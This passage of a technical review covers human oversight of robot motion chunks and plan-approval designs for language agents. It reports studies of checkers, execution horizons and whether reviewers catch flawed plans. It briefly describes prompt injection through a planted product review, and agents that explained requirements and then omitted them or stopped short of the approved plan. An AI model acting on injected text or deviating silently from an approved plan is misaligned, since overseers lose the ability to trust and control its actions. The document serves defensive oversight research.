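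The next step is to show the path in its surroundings. With *ERUPT* (2025), a toolkit for extended-reality headsets, the user watches a virtual robot perform the planned motion, walks around it to check the clearances, and only then sends the motion to the real robot. More detail isn't always better, though. In a six-person pilot, *ReachVox* (2025) showed the arm as a series of see-through copies along its path. The copies helped people judge how much space the arm would take up but hid important parts of the scene, and the main study left them out.

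A path doesn't show what will happen to the objects the robot touches. A simulator can show this, and so in principle can a model that generates video of the future. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) tested the video predictions of one such model, Cosmos Policy, in simulated tabletop tasks. For objects that the robot disturbed, the predicted positions had a median error of 6.5 mm, compared with 5.8 mm from assuming that the objects wouldn't move. A generated video could easily look convincing to an overseer and still be less accurate than that assumption.

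### How well people judge a robot's path

In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017) asked 32 people to judge whether a robot arm would hit blocks on a table. Each person saw the same 14 motions in three ways. In one, they watched the real arm move and pressed a button to stop it if they expected a collision. In the other two, the arm stayed still, and they saw its planned path either on a monitor or through a headset that overlaid it on the real table.

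| What people saw | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| The moving arm, with a stop button | 60% |
| The planned path on a monitor | 66% |
| The planned path through a headset | 76% |

The headset was significantly better than both alternatives. The monitor's advantage over watching the arm could have been due to chance. Everyone did the stop-button condition first, so lack of practice may explain part of its low score.

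Even with the best display, people misjudged one motion in four. The headset cut the time per judgement by 7.4 seconds, or 62%, compared with the monitor, which implies about 4.5 seconds instead of 12. That is fast enough for a planned motion that waits at a gate but too slow for a chunk that lasts half a second. The participants were novices using an early headset, and trained operators might do better. The study is old, but *ROS2MR* (2026), which describes a newer display of the same kind, still cites it.

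Without a preview, people may respond to the wrong cues. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely supervised a simulated one and took over when they thought it necessary. They tended to step in when the robot stalled. A robot that moves smoothly towards a mistake gives no such cue. Their corrections weren't reliably better than what the robot was about to do. The human's action had the higher estimated value in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the person and task.

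### Screening a chunk before the robot runs it

An automatic checker can test a chunk in the time a person takes to notice it. The checker also needs a fallback action for the robot when a chunk fails, because the arm may be moving and will soon run out of old actions.

CarryOn has a checker of this kind, called a shield. It locates everything near the arm with a depth camera and works out what the robot is allowed to touch, such as a carrot it has to pick up. It then predicts where the gripper and its load will be at each step of the chunk. If either comes too close to an obstacle at the ninth action, the shield releases only the first eight. If the first action is unsafe, the arm retreats a short way and the robot observes the scene again. Every action the shield releases is committed, so a display placed after the shield shows the committed actions.

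Wang, Liu and colleagues tested the shield in 900 simulated runs, using a model that already had extra safety training. The shield cut the share of runs with a safety violation from 52.6% to 6.1%. The share in which the robot finished the task without a violation barely changed, from 25.3% to 25.6%, so in most of the runs that the shield made safe, the robot still failed the task. On a real robot with an obstacle in its way, the shield raised the number of runs without contact from 0 to 20 out of 20.

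Some checkers alter the chunk instead of cutting it short. The one in *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) adjusts all the actions in a chunk together, and in its worked example the arm goes around a bottle it would otherwise have knocked over. A preview in such a system has to show the altered chunk, not the model's original. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) adjusts actions one at a time and triggers an emergency stop if it can't find a safe one.

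Changing the arm's path can take it to positions that weren't in the model's training data, where the model's next predictions may be poor. Römer and colleagues keep the arm on its intended path and change only its speed. Their software turns each chunk into a continuous trajectory. Many times during the chunk, it calculates everywhere that the robot and any nearby person could be over the next moments. It lets the robot go on only if the robot could still brake safely afterwards. If this check fails, the robot carries out the last braking motion that passed, so it always has a verified way to stop.

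In tests with a real arm working close to people, or to a printed face in the feeding task, the robot completed 80% of runs with this filter and 79% without it. It was breaking the safety limits 56% of the time without the filter and never with it. Moving when a collision was possible counted as breaking a limit, even if the robot hit nobody. In a sorting task, a filter that pushed the arm away from people cut the success rate to 43%, compared with 80% for a filter that braked. The guarantee holds only if the software has people's positions, to within a known error, and the maximum speed at which they can move.

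Bolla tried simulating each chunk in full before release. If the simulation predicted a violation, such as knocking over an object or pressing too hard, the software simulated 15 alternative chunks and chose the safest. On one set of tasks, the share of safe runs rose from 70.5% to 94.0%, while task success fell from 88% to 83%. But in 44% of the cases where the original chunk was unsafe, all 64 chunks that Bolla sampled from the model were unsafe too. The robot then had to fall back on lifting its arm.

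The simulation started from a perfect copy of the scene, which no real robot has. When Bolla shifted the objects in the copy by a median of about 3 mm, 70% of the safety gain disappeared on one set of tasks and 34% on another.

Learned checkers don't need a simulator, but they can learn the wrong thing. Bolla trained several to predict whether a chunk would cause a violation, then measured how often they scored an unsafe chunk as more dangerous than a safe one. Guessing would score 0.5. Across all situations, the best checkers reached 0.86, but so did a checker that saw only the scene. When comparing different chunks for the same scene, the checkers that did see the chunk reached only about 0.55. They had learned to recognise dangerous situations rather than dangerous actions, so a checker like this might be good enough to trigger a stop but can't be trusted to pick a safer chunk.

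Seligmann and colleagues' detector looks for disagreement between successive chunks, as described earlier, and for patterns inside the model that are unusual compared with its training data. It adds only 1–3 milliseconds. The researchers scored it by how well it balances missed failures against false alarms over all possible alarm thresholds, with 1 as a perfect score. On six real tasks it scored between 0.86 and 1.00 with one robot model but between 0.63 and 0.96 with π0.5. The share of failures it catches in use would depend on the threshold that a builder chose. Because a robot may change its plan once for a good reason, the detector smooths the disagreement over many chunks, which makes that signal slow to build up. The detector can also miss a robot that confidently does the wrong thing.

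*Pre-VLA* (2026) describes another learned checker, which evaluates each chunk before the robot executes it and has the model generate a new one if the rating is poor.

| Checker | Time needed | If the chunk fails |
|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues | 0.2 ms per check, plus 5 ms per chunk | Brake along the path |
| Seligmann and colleagues | 1–3 ms | Raise an alarm; the builder must add a fallback |
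| Wang and colleagues (CarryOn) | 21 ms, plus 171 ms to interpret the camera images | Run only the safe part, or retreat |
| *Pre-VLA* | 184 ms per chunk | Ask for another chunk |
| Bolla | 0.3–0.4 s if the chunk is safe, 5–8 s if not | Try other chunks, then lift the arm |

The times come from different computers, so only large differences mean much. A check that must finish before release adds to the delay between the image and the new chunk. If a robot kept moving at 50 actions a second and did the steps one after another, it would run about ten more old actions during CarryOn's 192 milliseconds. Bolla's robot carries out only a quarter of a second of each chunk before the next check, and simulating even a safe chunk takes longer than that on average, so the robot would have to stop and wait.

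A check before release can't account for what changes afterwards. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,000 trials in which a robot requested whole skills rather than chunks. Its checks before execution blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions, and other systems that checked in advance did equally well. But when conditions changed during a skill, those other systems detected none of the resulting violations, and continuous monitoring detected 61.3%. A chunk leaves less time for things to change than a whole skill, but half a second is enough for someone to reach into the arm's path.

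## Choosing how far ahead a robot should commit

A robot can give its overseer more time by carrying out more of each chunk before it takes new images. At 50 actions a second, an execution horizon of 10 actions commits the robot to 0.2 seconds of motion, and a horizon of 40 commits it to 0.8 seconds. If the preview appears as the first action starts, a checker that needs 0.3 seconds is too late to stop any of the 10 actions but can stop the last 25 of the 40. However, the longer horizon also makes the robot go four times as long without responding to anything new, including a hand in its path.

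Many robots fail more often when the horizon is very short, so a builder can sometimes lengthen it to give overseers more warning without lowering the robot's success rate. The reasons for these failures matter to an overseer because some of them disappear as models improve.

### Why success often peaks in the middle

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, plot success rate against execution horizon with everything else held constant. The result, which they call the success-horizon curve, typically rises and then falls. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Knows Its Limits*, ran the π0.5 model with chunks of 50 actions on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks. On one group of tasks, the robot succeeded 94.9% of the time when it ran 10 actions from each chunk, 87.1% with 30 and 71.5% with all 50. On a real arm, horizons of one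 to five actions often made the robot hesitate or stall. At 20 to 40 it often reached too far or hit the table, and above 40 it frequently dropped things.

The same researchers explain the peak with two costs. Suppose each switch to a new chunk costs c, and over a chunk of h actions the robot's drift from what a demonstrator would have done costs k × h × ln h. Then

cost per action = c/h + k ln h

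A longer horizon h spreads the penalty c for a switch over more actions but lets the robot drift further. If the drift penalty is k times the logarithm of h, the total penalty per action is lowest at h = c/k, so the best horizon is 12 actions when c is 12 times k. The logarithm is an assumption, and the formula supports only the claim that a best horizon exists.

Success can rise and fall more than once as the horizon grows. *PACE* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested every horizon from 1 to 50 actions on several simulated tasks. On a task involving a bell, success peaked near 6 actions, fell by almost 40 points around 25 and peaked again near 35. The best horizon was 8 actions for stacking bowls and 37 for emptying a bin, or 0.16 and 0.74 seconds at 50 actions a second. A horizon copied from another task may therefore be a poor choice.

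### Pauses the robot can't time

The formula doesn't explain why switching chunks causes problems. One reason is that people sometimes pause while demonstrating a task. Someone teaching a robot to open a drawer may pause at the handle to check the grip. The camera images hardly change during the pause, so a model that receives only the latest images can't tell the first step of the pause from the tenth.

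Suppose the demonstrator pauses for ten steps and then pulls. A model that copied these proportions exactly would have a one in ten chance of pulling at each step, and about one time in eight it would still be waiting after 20 steps. A model that slightly overestimates the chance of waiting may never move. If the robot instead runs ten or more actions from one prediction, it can get through the whole pause without deciding again.

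Zeng and colleagues tested this explanation on four simulated tasks: screwing a leg onto a table, pushing a T-shaped block into place, fitting a gear onto a shaft, and doing kitchen chores such as opening a microwave. Each model received the two most recent camera frames and predicted 15 actions, and the robot carried out between 1 and 15 of them. Fifteen actions lasted 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, depending on the task. The simulator waited while the model computed, so delays did not affect the results.

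With human demonstrations, success peaked at an intermediate horizon on all four tasks. The researchers then replaced the people with programs whose choices depended only on what the model could also observe. With the programs' demonstrations, a horizon of 1 was best, and success fell almost steadily as the horizon grew.

People differ from programs in many ways besides memory, so the most informative comparison is a second test of the program on the table-leg task. The researchers changed the program so that it paused for a hidden number of steps, followed a hidden plan and repeated its alignment movements a hidden number of times. Intermediate horizons again worked best. The changes also made the movements noisier, but the failures fit the memory explanation. At short horizons, robots repeatedly lined up with the table leg without ever picking it up. In the kitchen, one robot heading for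 the light switch turned towards a knob and hit it.

Giving the models more memory changed which horizon worked best. On the table-leg task with 200 human demonstrations, the best horizon fell from 6 with two frames of memory to 1 or 2 with 16 or 20 frames. On the other three tasks, replanning at every step became the best choice or close to it. But the gain in success can be small. With 1,000 demonstrations from the altered program, the best long-memory models reached 93.2% success at horizons below 4, while the best two-frame model reached 90.6% at a horizon of 6. With only 200 of these demonstrations, long-memory models still did poorly at the shortest horizons.

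The same pattern appeared in two real-world tasks for a two-armed robot: tipping a single pill out of a bottle, and sliding a paper slip into a plastic bag barely wider than the slip. The robot executed ten actions per second. Each table cell gives the success rate for the pill task, then for the bag task.

| Frames the model receives | Horizon 2 (0.2 s) | Horizon 4 (0.4 s) | Horizon 8 (0.8 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
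| 2 | 50%, 60% | 60%, 40% | 75%, 80% |
| 8 | 90%, 85% | 80%, 70% | 60%, 55% |
| 12 | 75%, 75% | 70%, 65% | 60%, 65% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, too few to be sure that 90% is really better than 75%. The shift from long to short horizons in both tasks is more convincing than any single figure. The researchers didn't try a horizon of 1 on the real robot.

This improvement makes it harder for overseers to intervene in time. A checker that needs 0.3 seconds could stop five of the eight actions that the two-frame robot commits to at its best horizon, but neither of the two that the better robot commits to. If models with longer memories become common, robots will probably commit to fewer actions at a time, and overseers who rely on committed actions will get less warning.

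### Errors that build on each other

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that, apart from any benefit related to memory, committing to several actions limits compounding errors. A small mistake takes the arm to a position that no demonstration included. The model's next prediction is a little worse there, which takes the arm further off course. In bad cases the error grows exponentially with the length of the task, even if the demonstrator has no memory and the model receives complete information.

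While the robot runs a chunk, its mistakes can't affect the predictions. If the arm is stable, meaning that the effect of a small disturbance dies away without correction from the model, the deviation shrinks before the model predicts again. Zhang and colleagues prove that under this condition, a long enough horizon keeps the total error within a fixed multiple of the model's error on the demonstrator's own path, however long the task. The necessary horizon is fairly short, and extending it further has little benefit. The guarantee doesn't apply when the model predicts a long chunk but the robot runs only the first action.

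The stability condition often holds for robot arms whose low-level controllers steer them towards target positions. When it doesn't hold, a longer horizon doesn't solve the problem, because a wrong action can quickly make things worse.

In a simulated tool-hanging task with 100 demonstrations, Zhang and colleagues found that slightly longer horizons greatly raised success. This seems to contradict the finding that a horizon of 1 is best when the demonstrator has no memory. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. When Zeng and colleagues cut their memoryless demonstrations to 100, the best horizon rose to 4. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, the curve of success against horizon shifted only slightly in favour of shorter horizons. They also taught the models to recover from their own failures, in three rounds of 40 corrections each, but this barely changed the curve.

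Another proposed reason is that the tool-hanging demonstrator succeeded only about 70% of the time. Keeping only the successful runs can make the demonstrations depend on the past even if the demonstrator's choices didn't. This remains a hypothesis, and the main tests of compounding errors covered only the table-leg task. The theory describes worst cases, so a robot that does well at a horizon of 1 doesn't refute it. A builder with 50 or 100 demonstrations should expect to need a longer horizon than a builder with 1,000.

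Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found evidence for both explanations. They also found that the robot doesn't always need to run whole chunks to benefit. They had it choose a new action at every step, but from an observation several steps old. On 90 simulated tasks, this succeeded 94.0% of the time, compared with 89.2% for chunks and 68.9% for choosing each action from the latest observation. But on tool hanging, it succeeded only 51.6% of the time, compared with 75.2% for chunks.

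Lazzati and colleagues don't discuss oversight, but their arrangement could suit it. If each action depends on an observation from ten steps earlier, the robot can compute and show that action almost ten steps before running it. Overseers then get the same warning for every action, whereas with chunks they get none for the first action. However, the model has to run at every step. Choosing the delay at random for each action brought success at tool hanging back up to 71.8%, but some of those delays are zero, so some actions would come without warning.

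### When the object is moving

In tests with moving objects, Li and colleagues varied both how far ahead the model predicted and how many of the predicted actions the robot carried out. In simulation, predicting about one second ahead worked best, or 25 actions on one benchmark and 30 on another.

The best execution horizon depended on how long the model had been trained. On the conveyor belt, a version trained for 1,000 steps did best with a horizon of 5 actions (71.1% success), while one trained for 5,000 steps did best with 15 (66.7%). At 20 actions a second, these horizons last 0.25 and 0.75 seconds, during which the faster belt carries a cube 1.25 and 3.75 cm. The longer-trained version barely moved during the first few actions of each chunk. With a shorter horizon, the scene had hardly changed when the robot replanned, so the model predicted the same slow start again and the robot stayed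 almost still.

Running the actions faster helped more than changing the horizon. On the faster belt, going from 20 to 30 actions a second raised the best method's success rate from 13% to 93% and another's from 0% to 33%, with 15 trials each. The robot finished the same chunk in two-thirds of the time, so the cube had moved less before the next image. An overseer would also have a third less time to stop the same number of committed actions, so a builder should record horizons in seconds as well as in actions.

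### Letting the horizon vary

Reaching across an empty table and pushing a peg into a hole need different horizons, so several recent methods choose a new horizon for each chunk of actions.

AutoHorizon, the method in *VLA Knows Its Limits*, uses the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly each predicted action draws on the others. Actions draw heavily on the start and end of the predicted chunk, and this influence drops sharply with distance. AutoHorizon treats the point where it drops as the limit of what the model can reliably predict and has the robot run the actions before that point.

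PACE uses only the predicted motion to decide how much of a chunk to run. Arms tend to slow down when they grasp, release or make contact, so PACE calculates the arm's speed through the chunk, smooths it and finds the first pronounced dip. The robot runs the chunk up to that dip, or all of it if there is none.

*Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies* (Zhao, Bogdanovic and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network to the robot's original model. The network uses the current observation and the whole predicted chunk of actions to choose how many of those actions the robot carries out before the model predicts again. It learns by trial and error from whether the robot completes the task, while the original model stays unchanged.

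| Method | Simulated test | Fixed horizon | Changing horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoHorizon | LIBERO, four groups of tasks | 91.9–97.6% | 92.1–98.0% |
| PACE | 50 two-armed tasks | 57.8% | 64.2% |
| Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction | Attaching a table leg | 70.3% | 95.2% |
| Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction | Inserting three pegs | 71.5% | 93.2% |

The gains from AutoHorizon and PACE aren't directly comparable. AutoHorizon was tested against the best fixed horizon found by exhaustive search, so it mainly saves the builder that search. PACE was tested against a single horizon of 25 for all 50 tasks, which is easier to beat. When Nie and colleagues ran both methods on those tasks, AutoHorizon reached 59.0%. On real robots, PACE raised average success from 50.7% to 70.4% compared with running whole chunks. But on the one real task where Nie and colleagues also tried a fixed horizon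 of 5, the fixed horizon scored 87% and PACE 88%, although PACE ran the model far less often.

The trained network's gains look the most impressive, but they come from simulations in which the model received exact object positions instead of images. Li and colleagues tested another method, which shortens the horizon when the model's sampled predictions disagree. It never beat the best fixed horizon on the conveyor belt, and computing the extra samples doubled the wait for a new action to almost 0.3 seconds.

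Changing the horizon also changes how much warning the overseer gets. In one successful bowl-stacking run, PACE set horizons of 27, 30 and 31 actions while the arm was approaching and carrying a bowl, 7 while it lined the bowl up, and 43 afterwards. At 50 actions a second, the 43 actions would last 0.86 seconds, so a checker that needs 0.3 seconds could stop the last 28 of them, but it could not stop any of the 7. Zhao and colleagues' network likewise often set a horizon near 1 during the tightest peg insertion.

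The warning is shortest around contact, when a robot is likely to crush, spill or jam something. The robot gets fresh images more often at these moments and can correct a small misalignment without help, but fresh images don't help if it has picked up the wrong object. Overseers should plan for the shortest horizon the method can choose, since the average will be misleading.

### A long forecast with a short commitment

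A builder can have a robot show a long forecast but commit to little of it, because the robot can discard most of each chunk. Predicting further ahead can also improve the actions the robot carries out. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict chunks of different lengths and had the robot run ten actions from each. Average success on six tasks rose from 57.2% for models that predicted 10 actions to 77.9% for models that predicted 50. Nie and colleagues suggest that learning longer stretches of a demonstration teaches the model how a movement develops. Longer isn't always better, since one-second chunks worked best in Li and colleagues' tests with moving objects, but one second is still much longer than many of the commitments above.

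When a robot discards part of its plan and makes a new one, the overseer is less certain of what it will do. In a shoe-placing run that Nie and colleagues examined, the new plan often differed from the discarded part of the old one. The robot could replace a harmless forecast with a harmful one and start the new motion at once.

A forecast can help a checker stop the robot even if the robot hasn't committed to the predicted motion. If the forecast shows the arm hitting a glass in 0.8 seconds, a checker with a latency of 0.3 seconds can halt the arm in time. Sometimes the stop will be a false alarm because the robot would have changed course anyway. The checker can only catch harmful movements that appear in the forecast early enough. If 80 out of 100 appear at least 0.3 seconds before they run, even a perfect checker can use the forecast to stop at most 80.

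Real-time chunking makes forecasts steadier by pulling new actions towards old ones. Zeng and colleagues object that such methods make the robot less reactive, so a builder who uses them is in effect partly returning to long commitments.

### A procedure for choosing the horizon

1. **Measure the overseer's latency on the real robot.** Convert it into actions at the speed the robot will use.

2. **Plot the success-horizon curve for the actual task.** Include a horizon of 1 and several longer ones, and use the real computing delays. Reproduce the disturbances the robot will meet at work, because they can move the peak. When Zhao and colleagues added noise to the robot's movements, the best fixed horizon fell from 6 to 2. Twenty trials per horizon will reveal only large differences.

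3. **Choose the shortest horizon that performs about as well as the best.** If short horizons do badly, watch the failures. Stalling or endless realignment suggests that the model needs more memory, and a robot that wanders off course may need more demonstrations. Fixing the model may be better than accepting a long commitment.

4. **Compare the committed time with the latency.** Count how many committed actions the overseer could still stop. If there are too few, don't simply lengthen the horizon past the peak, which makes failures more likely in order to give someone time to catch them. Have an automatic checker examine each chunk before release, or slow the arm down. For the riskiest movements, make the robot wait at a gate.

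5. **Measure how well the forecast holds.** Log every forecast and compare it with the action that eventually ran at the same moment, separately for 0.1 seconds ahead, 0.2 seconds ahead and so on. Include failed runs and runs with contact. The results show how far ahead a checker can look before false alarms become intolerable.

6. **Set limits on a horizon that varies.** Cap it so that the robot never goes too long without new images. Show the overseer the current committed length, and test the stop control at the shortest horizon the software can choose.

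7. **Repeat the measurements after retraining the model or changing the robot's speed.** Li and colleagues' best horizon tripled between two versions of the same model.

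## Asking for approval of a language agent's whole plan

A robot seldom commits to more than about a second of motion, which leaves a person almost no time to review it. A language agent can write out an hour's work before doing any of it, then wait until someone has read the plan. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor offer this as a "plan mode". But a plan only describes actions, and the agent still has to turn the description into tool calls after the overseer approves it.

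### Planning first or choosing one step at a time

Many language agents choose each step only after seeing the result of the last one. Researchers call this pattern ReAct, for "reasoning and acting". If a user asks such an agent to book a flight, it searches, reads the results, picks a flight and then works out how to pay, so a preview can show only the next action.

A plan-then-execute agent works in a different order:

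1. The model reads the request and the descriptions of its tools. A coding agent may also read files and run commands that change nothing.
2. It writes a list of steps for the whole task.
3. The software pauses so that the overseer can edit, approve or reject the plan.
4. After approval, the agent turns the first step into a tool call, filling in details such as dates, file names and amounts.
5. It passes the result to later steps and continues down the list.

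The value of approving a plan depends on how much the agent can change it afterwards. An agent with a fixed plan has to follow it even if a step turns out to be missing. Other agents revise the plan as they run, but the overseer has approved only the earlier version.

In *RunAgent*, Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues (2026) describe plans written in ordinary sentences, with a few keywords that fix the order of the steps. IF marks a condition, GOTO jumps to another step, and FORALL repeats a step for every item on a list. They added FORALL because models tended to process only some of the items. The software detects the keywords, so a jump goes to the step named in the plan. But a language model still judges whether a condition holds, and often decides how to carry out a step.

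A stricter design compiles the plan into a program. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, argue that a model should write the whole program before it sees any website content. An interpreter, which is ordinary software rather than a model, then runs the program. Website content can fill in values and determine which existing branch runs, but it can't add an action. *SPA* (2026) describes the same kind of interpreter for agents that keep information from one request to the next.

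The main purpose of asking for approval of the whole plan is to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Approving a plan written in plain language doesn't prevent this. If a step is "add the best headphones under $200 to the cart" and a model chooses what to click based on the page, a planted product review can still influence the click.

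Even a compiled program's effects can depend on its data, as with OpenClaw's command with the keep list. If a shop owner approves a program that deletes negative reviews, a model still has to decide at run time which reviews are negative, and it may get some of them wrong.

Piet and colleagues reviewed the 860 tasks in WebArena, a set of test tasks on simulated websites, and judged that a fixed program could do 81% of them on its own and the rest with a model to interpret text. They judged that no task needed a new plan partway through. This is an upper limit, because they didn't run an agent and they assumed that every site offered a complete set of functions for programs to call. The existing interface of WebArena's forum supports only 33% of the forum tasks. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) notes that developers have so far used such designs only where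 an agent has a few well-defined tools. Some requests, such as "read my emails and complete all the action items", can't be turned into a fixed program in advance because the steps depend on what the emails say.

### What operators approve at a particle accelerator

The Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, California, is a particle accelerator that supplies X-rays and ultraviolet light to more than 40 experimental stations. Its control room uses an assistant built on Osprey, a plan-first framework. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulcal, 2025) describes the framework using a real request.

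The accelerator's insertion devices are rows of magnets with an adjustable gap between them. An operator asked the assistant to look up each device's smallest and largest gap over three days, then write a script to move the device from its largest gap to its smallest and back. The script would try 30 positions, wait five seconds at each, and measure the beam's size.

Osprey first selects the tools that seem relevant and then writes a complete plan. Here the plan covered finding the right control channels among more than 10,000, retrieving the old readings, working out the range, generating and running the script, and plotting the result. If planning mode is on, Osprey then stops, and the operator can approve, edit or reject individual steps. The software saves its state, so it can resume where it stopped however long the operator takes.

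Osprey also requires explicit consent for every step that controls the accelerator, though analysis that only reads data can run without approval. It can pause to show the code it has generated, which the operator can change.

The second gate matters in this example because only the finished script shows how far the magnets will move. When the operator approves the plan, the script doesn't exist yet, and its range depends on readings that Osprey hasn't retrieved. An operator reading the plan could still object to moving the magnets at all, or notice that the waiting time was missing.

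When a step fails, Osprey can retry it a limited number of times or write a new plan. Anyone deploying such a system has to decide whether the new plan goes back to the operator for approval. Hellert and colleagues estimate that the request would have taken an expert a couple of hours. Their example shows that the arrangement works on a running accelerator, but it doesn't test whether operators would notice a bad plan.

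### Whether people notice a flawed plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. Each person worked through six everyday tasks with an agent in a simulated environment. Some could edit the plan before it ran, some could approve or correct each action during the run, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The agent's original plans were correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three. Participants then said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

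The table gives the share of participants who trusted each plan, calculated from the results of the two groups that couldn't edit it. The last column shows how often the agent succeeded without human involvement.

| Task | Original plan | People who trusted it | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 80–89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card debt | Flawed | 79–89% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90–97% | 44% |
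| Change an alarm | Correct | 94–97% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 84–87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

People trusted the flawed plans about as often as the correct ones. Across all the groups, the correlation between a plan's quality and people's trust in it was 0.06. Trusting the credit card plan was not unreasonable, since it usually worked. Trust was most clearly misplaced in the currency plan, which put two transactions into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one of them.

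Letting people edit the plans raised the success rate for the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%. But people also edited plans that were already correct, and the average quality of these three plans fell from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. In the alarm task, these edits led to significantly more failures.

The plan for the Japan task was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, a mistake nobody could have found by reading the plan. Success rose from 3–6% to 22–23% when people could check each action, so most of them still missed the mistake or failed to fix it. Averaged over all six tasks, no form of involvement significantly changed the success rate.

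He and colleagues also examined 717 runs that started from a top-quality plan. About a third failed. In 48.9% of these failures, the agent chose the right actions but got at least one argument wrong, such as a date or an amount. In nearly all the others, it couldn't produce a valid action. It chose the wrong kind of action in only 2.6% of the failures.

The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is long out of date. A current model would make far fewer of these mistakes, but people may be no better at spotting the ones that remain. The participants were paid volunteers with no money or travel plans of their own at stake, so they may have read less carefully than real users would.

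### Approval in real software projects

Engineers at the software company Atlassian used an agent called HULA on real tasks from their issue tracker. HULA proposed which files to change and how, and an engineer could edit the plan or ask for another before approving it. Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues (2024), in *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents*, report that engineers approved 433 of 527 plans, or 82%.

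The 82% approval rate is a poor measure of the plans' quality. HULA produced code for 376 issues, but engineers submitted only 95 of the changes for review by colleagues, and 56 ended up in the product. In a survey, 41% of the participating engineers agreed that the plans accurately matched the issue. In an earlier test on 369 completed issues, HULA had identified on average only 30% of the files that needed changing. Engineers risked very little by approving a doubtful plan, because HULA would only write code that they could throw away. The same approval rate would be much more worrying if the agent could act on a live system straight afterwards.

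Some developers rely on the plan even when they judge the finished work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that several treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. They checked the plan in place of much of the code, which is safe only if the agent keeps to its plan. Few watched the agent while it ran, and one developer said, "I don't care what it does in between." Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and the developers mostly gave agents small tasks, so this reliance on plans may be more or less common elsewhere.

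Some people don't read an agent's plan closely before approving it. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners for *WAYPOINT*, and six of them skimmed plans, limited their reading time or just let them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result later. One said that after repeated confirmations they had got into the habit of pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Another had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then omit them from the code.

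### A plan designed for review

Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, an extension for a code editor, to make plans easier to question. A Waypoint plan begins with its scope, what it leaves out, and which files and systems the agent could not inspect. It labels the agent's assumptions and gives the evidence for each, or notes that there is none. It also marks important decisions and lists the alternatives the agent rejected. Each phase ends with criteria for judging whether it is complete. The exact edits and commands stay collapsed until the reviewer opens them.

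The reviewer can comment on any passage, reject an assumption or edit the text. Assumptions and decisions count as accepted unless the reviewer rejects them, so the reviewer doesn't have to confirm each one. Nothing runs until the reviewer accepts the whole plan.

Sixteen people, most of them developers, each planned two new features for a bookmark manager that none of them knew, one with Waypoint and the other with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Agents then carried out all 32 plans without help.

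| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Requests to correct or add behaviour | 7 | 15 |
| Reviewers' requirements that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average time to carry out the plan | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |

Reviewers using Waypoint asked for more of the things that matter, and more of what they asked for ended up in the code. The better review may not have caused the second result, because Waypoint also tells the agent to check each criterion and record evidence while it works. Agents in ordinary plan mode ignored seven requirements, and six of those concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in small increments, which such instructions would encourage even without better review.

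All 32 implementations passed the researchers' tests of the requested features, as did 16 that agents produced without a plan. But the tests covered only part of the work. One implementation from ordinary plan mode passed even though the agent had stopped before building the planned web and mobile screens.

Participants were more willing to let an agent carry out a Waypoint plan unattended (3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.38). They did no better on a three-question comprehension quiz, but only one question concerned the plan itself, so the quiz could easily have missed an improvement. Still, a better-looking plan could raise an overseer's confidence more than their understanding.

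### How much of the plan to show

The strongest reason to show the whole plan is that some errors are omissions, such as a missing backup, which an overseer can't spot by looking at one step. The whole plan also shows where a series of harmless-looking steps is heading. But its later steps rest on guesses about results the agent doesn't have yet, and a long plan encourages overseers to skim. One participant in He and colleagues' study called the plans "far, far too detailed".

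Showing only the next few steps suits work in which each result changes what comes next, such as tracing a fault. The preview is shorter than a whole plan and uses more recent information. But the overseer has to come back several times and may approve three steps without realising that the fourth will be irreversible.

A preview of only the next step can include the actual file name or amount, so it is the best kind for catching a wrong argument, but it is also the most tiring to review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that 30.8% of the software practitioners it surveyed reviewed changes step by step. One interviewee complained that following an agent too closely turned the user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

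Osprey asks for approval of the whole plan and then of each step that controls the machine. This is probably a good default for other agents too, since the overseer only has to review the overall approach and the few actions that could do damage.

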